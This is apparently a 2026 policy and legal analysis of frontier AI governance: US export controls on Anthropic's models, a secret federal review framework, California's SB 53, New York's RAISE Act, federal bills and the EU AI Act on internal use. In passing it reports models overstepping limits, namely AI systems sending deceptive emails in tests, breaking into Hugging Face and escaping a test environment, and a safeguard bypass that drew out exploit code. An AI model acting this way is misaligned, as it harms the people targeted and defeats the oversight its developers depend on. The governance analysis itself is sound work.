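On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its new model, and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

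Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quoted the letter and noted that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary.

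Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By phrasing their requests in a certain way, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

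If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and officials described the dispute differently. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require a review.

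Lutnick relaxed the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Organisations on an attached list could use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. For four days, the government decided by name who could use a commercial product. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

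On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research.

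### Why using a model might count as an export

Export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods, and knowledge can reach another country without a shipment. The regulations therefore treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, a chip company in Texas may need a licence before it shows a restricted design to a Chinese engineer in the next office.

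Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters about semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he gave. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns the risk of foreign military intelligence services obtaining an item, and applies to specific countries such as China and Russia.

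The main legal difficulty is whether typing a question into Fable 5 releases any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user sees an answer and never the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. It also says that a bill in Congress would create the power that the letter assumed already existed.

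The department could answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on its responses. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide the case.

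A control on access applies whatever stage a model has reached. The June letter affected development by stopping foreign engineers at Anthropic from working with the models. On its terms, it also barred foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It ended deployment as well, because the company could not separate foreign customers from American ones. A rule triggered by release would not have affected Anthropic's staff, and one on internal use would not have affected its customers.

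The controls also have a stronger legal basis before a model is deployed than after. An engineer who handles the weights directly probably receives controlled technology, while a customer who asks the model for help with a spreadsheet probably doesn't. The EU AI Act works the other way round, since the Commission's powers are clearest once a model is on the market.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

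While Anthropic's models were unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model's release in advance. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

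OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had approved these companies. OpenAI used milder wording in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that this kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

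CAISI ran further tests over the next two weeks, while OpenAI's technical experts were in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. OpenAI said government leaders had approved the release, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). But a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' July *Scoop* (2026).

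Both accounts can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, so officials had no formal permission to give. But the company held back a finished product at their request and launched it after they raised no further objection, much as it would have under a permit system.

### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the voluntary framework was complete by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went over the finished framework with these and other large companies, but did not plan to publish it.

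Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. Officials from several parts of the government review the models. They prefer to test a version close to the public release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to change the model.

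During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed usage logs and limited employee access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, inferred that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model while officials examine it. If so, a procedure designed for releases would also limit internal use, although only for a month.

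The exclusion of open models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the order because, as Nolan notes, it leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials. It's easier to defend on practical grounds, because the government cannot expect Chinese developers to volunteer for review. American developers of open models had mixed feelings about the exclusion. It spares them a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

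Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the text released. The text was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and there was no sign of publication by early December.

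Outsiders therefore cannot tell how officials have applied the framework. There appears to be no public list of the models that companies have submitted or that the NSA's director has designated. Anthropic has continued to limit its Mythos models to vetted organisations, but it did this in April without any framework, so the limit may be the company's own policy.

The effect on foreign governments is also unclear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. According to Conner, nobody outside can say whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

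### Licence or voluntary cooperation

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contains the most detailed criticism. It argues that officials now set the standards for powerful models, choose the early users and influence the release date, all without a statute or public rules. A president could use such a system to help friends and punish enemies. The article's hypothetical example is a government that lets only one political party use the latest model before an election. But the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed (Fortune, 2026).

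Some people who usually want less regulation have also been critical. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The comparison is fair with regard to delay, since companies had to answer questions about their models under Biden's 2023 order, but none was asked to postpone a launch.

The danger behind the administration's case is real. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system could help a criminal as easily as a security team. Nolan also reported that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The testers had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the results don't show how the commercial versions behave, but they do suggest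 that governments have good reason to examine such models early.

Officials can also point to cooperation that began before any threat. Axios reported that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government since before the June letter, which weakens the argument that OpenAI took part only because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein contrasts that process with what Anthropic got, an export letter without standards, based on disputed technical facts.

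The critics' best evidence is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure. After that answer, a company would be unwise to treat the framework as entirely optional. The order contains no penalty, but export controls can serve as one, at least until a court rules that they don't extend to ordinary use of a model.

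Some people object to any delay, even if the process is fair. Trump rejected the May draft over concerns about speed, and American developers are competing with each other and with Chinese companies whose open models face no review. A delay also means that defenders who aren't on the list of partners wait longer for access. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June, security teams in allied countries lost access too.

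This objection is convincing against a 90-day or open-ended review, but less so against one capped at 30 days. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began. Some delay is useful for a model that finds unknown flaws, because companies need time to write fixes and their customers need time to install them. A general release on the first day would give attackers the tool at the same time as defenders.

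### Limited release as a separate stage

Mythos Preview shows why dividing a model's life into development and deployment is misleading. People outside Anthropic were using the model, but the company knew who all the users were, kept the weights and could end anyone's access. Mistakes are much easier to correct at this stage than after a model has reached hundreds of millions of people.

The risks also differ from those of a general release. Partners often get a more dangerous version than the public does, because safeguards against hacking would hinder legitimate security work. Fewer people have access, but each can do more harm, so it matters more that the developer checks their identities and protects their accounts. Someone who steals one partner's login may gain abilities that no ordinary customer has.

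A limited release may be a trial run for a general one, as with GPT-5.6, where OpenAI also wanted to see whether its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. It may also be the only release a model ever gets. If limited release legally counts as just a trial, a company could supply a powerful model to hundreds of organisations for years without meeting the rules for deployment. But if it counts as full deployment, a developer must complete every formality before admitting its first partner, and so has less reason to proceed cautiously.

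Giving early access only to selected partners creates a problem that a general release does not, because a bank with access can repair its systems before its competitors know that anything is wrong. In April Anthropic chose the partners alone. The order now gives officials a part in the choice, which may help small hospitals and local utilities that a technology company would overlook, but the government has not published any selection criteria.

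### Model M under the framework

Suppose Model M's developer keeps the weights to itself and plans to give its partners access on 1 August and the public access on 1 September. Whether the model is covered depends on its hacking ability, so the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train it are irrelevant. If the developer takes part, the government's review could begin on 2 July, 30 days before the partners get access. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, the review could begin only on 2 August, when the partners would already be using the model.

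An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received could arrive in any month:

| Month | Event | Voluntary framework | Effect of an export-control letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training starts | The developer may ask whether the model will be covered | Foreign engineers need a licence to work on it |
| June | Staff begin using the model | No separate step | Foreign staff lose access |
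| July | The government reviews the model | Up to 30 days, with limits on staff access | Foreign staff and outside testers from abroad lose access |
| August | Selected partners get access | The developer and officials choose them together | Foreign partners, and American partners' foreign employees, lose access |
| September | The model opens to the public | No further step | Everyone may lose access |
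| November | An update ships | The order does not mention updates | Everyone may lose access |

The review would be awkward for the developer, whose staff will have relied on Model M for a month by the time the review starts. If the reported limits on access are strict, staff would have to go back to an older model in July. The developer could avoid this by submitting Model M before staff began using it, but officials prefer a version that is nearly ready for release.

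The developer could also refuse to take part. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and the developer could give its partners access in August as planned. It would then have to consider what Kessler told Congress, and whether it could distinguish its foreign users from its American ones at short notice. If it published the weights instead, the framework would not apply, and a letter from the Commerce Department could not retrieve the downloaded copies.

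## State laws in California and New York, and bills in Congress

Federal review of new models is voluntary, but California has had a binding law on the most capable models since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both laws are much milder than SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed duties on developers before they started training a model.

### SB 1047 and its veto

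California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before the first training run, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down, then publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General.

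The bill's next duties applied before the developer first used the model for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not use or release the model. A company that used a new model only internally, for example for accounting, would therefore have had the same duties as one that sold it to the public.

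Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

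The objection about context is a good one for harms such as unfair hiring, and the EU AI Act regulates high-risk systems by their use for much the same reason. It is weaker for the harms SB 1047 covers, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework assistant. The objection about small models is stronger, but it applies equally to the law Newsom signed a year later, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

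After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. The legislature based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

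| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | No duty tied to a particular training run |
| Before internal use | Risk assessment; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Whatever the developer's own framework requires |
| Before release | The same assessment and ban | A public report |
| After an incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
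| Every year | Independent audit | The developer reviews its framework |
| Highest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed far larger fines, but only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 also dropped the duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Under SB 1047, these companies would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work.

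### What SB 53 requires at each stage

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into several runs. The 2024 federal proposal left that point open. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

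A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework for all its frontier models. The framework explains how the company identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects the weights of unreleased models. The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

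SB 53 doesn't specify how much of this risk is acceptable, and no official has to approve the framework. A company can therefore comply easily by promising little, whereas making ambitious promises exposes it to a fine if it breaks them. Publication puts some pressure on companies to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

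The next duty depends on the word "deploy", which in SB 53 means roughly what "release" means elsewhere. A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count, so a developer can send an unfinished model to an outside testing company without triggering deployment duties.

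California's law does not require a fee or a minimum number of users, so a limited release can count as deployment. The organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software were doing more than evaluating it, which suggests that supplying it to them was deployment under that law. A partner that tries out a model for a month while using it for real work is harder to classify, because the test is the "primary purpose" and the law does not explain how to determine it.

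A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can include all this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

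The company can publish the report on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object first. The report is more useful for checking later whether the company did what it promised in its framework.

SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment, but covers it separately. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials who need the information may see them.

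These provisions cover a stage that most AI laws omit, but they depend heavily on the developer, which decides when use has become extensive and how to assess the risk, while the state receives only a summary.

### Incidents and penalties

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These deadlines apply at any stage, including testing.

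However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

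The theft of a frontier model's weights would therefore not have to be reported if nobody was hurt. OpenAI might also not have had to report to California when its models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. There were no reported injuries, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

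The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. These employees may be the state's best source of information on internal use, because the quarterly summaries come from the company itself.

### The first year in California

There is little public evidence yet on how well SB 53 works. Companies' incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. The law doesn't require a public summary of the assessments of internal use.

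In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and on the government to check their claims. They see this as a response to the "evidence dilemma", the risk of acting either too early or too late, because the companies' disclosures should help lawmakers write better rules.

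The Carnegie report treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The second recommendation makes sense because the definition of an incident leaves out so much. The report also calls for California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would probably happen inside a company before any release.

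The report's favourable view of SB 53's basic design deserves some caution, because one of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose recommendations the law follows, and has since joined Anthropic. But the report calls the law only a first step.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

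Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the New York law's text with language from California's SB 53, including the definition of covered models, and postponed the law's start to 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law still differs from SB 53 in a few important ways.

The clearest difference is how quickly developers must report incidents. New York requires a report within 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, while California usually allows 15 days. If a company discovers an incident on 1 October 2027 that counts in both states and poses no imminent danger, it must report it in New York by 4 October and in California by 16 October. New York's deadline will probably determine when the company completes its investigation, because sending one state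 an account that the other hasn't seen would be awkward.

New York also requires developers to file disclosures, according to Davis Polk. This is closer to registration than anything in California's SB 53, under which companies publish their documents without registering with the state first. New York's Department of Financial Services enforces the RAISE Act and has broad power to make rules, so it may be able to clarify terms that California leaves to the developer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

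In her approval memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul accepts that a developer may know little about an incident involving a version of its model that an unrelated company has modified. The developer can explain the limits of its knowledge in its report. This is particularly relevant to models with downloadable weights, whose developers may not learn of a modified version until an incident occurs.

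Since New York took so much of its text from California, it probably treats internal use in much the same way.

### Attempts to displace state law

A company that sells one model nationwide would prefer one set of rules, and some members of Congress want federal law to override, or preempt, the states' laws. In November 2025, Republicans were again trying to prevent states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

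In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

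Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects rules to keep differing from state to state after the November midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard.

### Three federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would regulate AI models just before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The testing would resemble the review that Trump's 2026 order made voluntary, but it would be compulsory. Models that developers use only internally would apparently not need the test. The bill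 has not become law.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026 as part of their broader plan, would apply at every stage. The sponsors' text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies SB 53's definition of "deploy" and many of its duties, but adds some that start earlier. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without paying a fee and filing a statement with the Commerce Department about its ownership and contacts. A company would have 90 days to file after it first qualified as large, so a newcomer could start training before it registered.

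The bill defines a large developer as a company that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years and had revenue of more than $50 million. The biggest companies would also need continuous assessment by a licensed independent organisation, which would report at least every six months and examine internal use as well as released models.

The FRONTIER Act would also fill the main gap in California's definition of an incident. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt, usually within 72 hours. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

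Unlike California's law, the bill has a provision for limited releases. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons could send its transparency report to the Commerce Department and delay publishing it until the model's wider release. Officials would then know about a programme like Project Glasswing without the developer having to reveal the model's capabilities to attackers.

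The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violating either could cost $10 million a day. This speed would help in a real emergency, but courts could not review a provisional order until the final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could keep a product off the market for weeks.

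On the other hand, the bill would require a final order to have a written factual basis, which Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic lacked. It would also make such orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent a repeat of the June export controls, unless the department could show it was acting for another reason.

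In return, states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. That would displace most of SB 53, though its whistleblower protections might survive because the bill doesn't list them among the subjects it covers. The bill doesn't postpone the displacement of state law, but it gives large developers at least a year to publish a framework. During that time, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, and the federal one wouldn't yet apply.

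In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

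The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, revives SB 1047's idea of a shutdown capability. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and would set fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

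The kill switch bill, which Congress has not passed, would act mainly after deployment. Tom's Hardware describes the bill's orders as a response to catastrophic harm from a deployed model, but Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers more broadly to systems that "can cause" such harm. In August, Lieu argued for the bill by citing AI systems that had hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Several of those accidents happened during testing. If the power covers only deployed models, it would not apply to a similar accident in a laboratory.

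### Model M under SB 53

Suppose Model M's developer operates in California and starts training in January 2027. Its revenue of more than $500 million makes it a large frontier developer.

| Month | Event | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Training starts | Have a published framework and follow it, including its security measures for unreleased weights |
| June | Staff begin using the model | Assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and cover it in the next quarterly summary |
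| August | Selected partners get access | Publish the transparency report, unless the partners are mainly evaluating the model |
| September | The model opens to the public | Publish the report now if it was not due in August; send a quarterly summary |
| November | An update ships | Publish a new report if the developer judges the model "substantially modified" |

The developer doesn't have to tell the state that training has started. Read literally, the law covers the company before it covers Model M, because a "frontier model" is one already trained with more than 10^26 operations. Model M would not pass that threshold until February, even with all 100,000 chips running at full speed. An accident in the first weeks might therefore not be reportable, although the company already counted as a frontier developer.

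In June the developer could argue that a small trial among its engineers isn't yet extensive use. That argument would be hard to maintain by July if most of the staff relied on Model M every day. If in August the developer asks the partners for test results and forbids them to use the model in their own products, it can probably wait until September to publish its report. If the partners use Model M to serve their own customers, the report is due by the day they get access.

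## Models used only inside the company that built them

The developer's staff start using Model M in June, two months before any outsider gets access. Most of the laws described so far contain little that applies to those two months. SB 53 requires large developers to manage the risks of "extensive" internal use, and the export controls of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign employees. Elsewhere, a regulator first has to decide whether staff use counts as development, release or something else.

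### Why staff use is hard to classify

Suppose an engineer asks Model M to repair the company's billing software. The goal is to fix the software rather than to study the model, and customers will receive wrong invoices if the repair is bad. But the company may record the model's mistakes and use them in further training, so the work is also a test.

Development and internal use can overlap. Anthropic's staff, for example, were relying on Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still building it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic reports that it gave staff several versions for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training. More employees adopted them over time.

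Staff also get a different kind of access from customers. As Kwon and Casper explain, an employee with the right permissions may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. That employee could cause harm deliberately or by writing careless instructions. Companies can also let one model direct several others with little human supervision, and the group may behave in ways that none of the models does alone. But an employer knows who its users are and can withdraw their access at once, which is partly why companies accept weaker safeguards for internal use than for external use.

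Researchers worry most about companies using their internal models to build the next ones. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, has improved Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of those same Gemini models. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use the most advanced future systems inside their own companies first.

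Companies disclose little about how long they use models internally before release. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release in 2023. Pistillo quotes passages confirming that staff used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release, but the passages give no dates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. That figure measures a gap in ability, and a company could keep a particular model internal for much longer or never release it.

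In one case, the public heard what a model had achieved well before they could try it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had announced the result about two months earlier, but in late July only a limited group of staff had access to the model.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo's chapter examines the arguments for and against the Act covering it. Pistillo thinks the Act arguably covers most internal use, but accepts that the question remains open. The chapter builds on a memorandum that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research summarised in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The chapter predates the July 2026 amendment, which left the relevant definitions unchanged.

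The argument that the Act covers internal use is strongest for AI systems. A provider that starts using its own system puts it into service, and the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between staff and customers.

This step is sound but has little effect by itself. Most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses, and an assistant that writes code or plans experiments is not normally high-risk. The duties to assess systemic risks and protect model weights apply to general-purpose models, which a provider can place on the market but not put into service.

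Opponents of covering internal models can argue that a company that gives a model to its own staff has not put it on any market, and that lawmakers could have added "putting into service" to the rules for models if they had wanted to. They can also cite Article 3(63), which excludes models still in research or development.

One of Pistillo's replies, and the weakest argument for coverage, is to read "market" broadly. The Act's definition refers to a commercial activity, and the EU's deforestation regulation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. On this reading, giving employees a model for company work would count as putting it on the market. Pistillo acknowledges that market entry and first use would then mean almost the same thing, although the Act defines them separately. The reading also fits poorly with the word "supply", because the general law on goods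 assumes that somebody else receives the product.

### Recital 97

Pistillo's better reply relies on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Employees rarely work with bare weights. They use a chat window or a coding tool that connects the model to the company's files, and that combination is a system. If this reading of the recital is correct, nearly every general-purpose model in serious use inside the company that built it counts as placed on the market.

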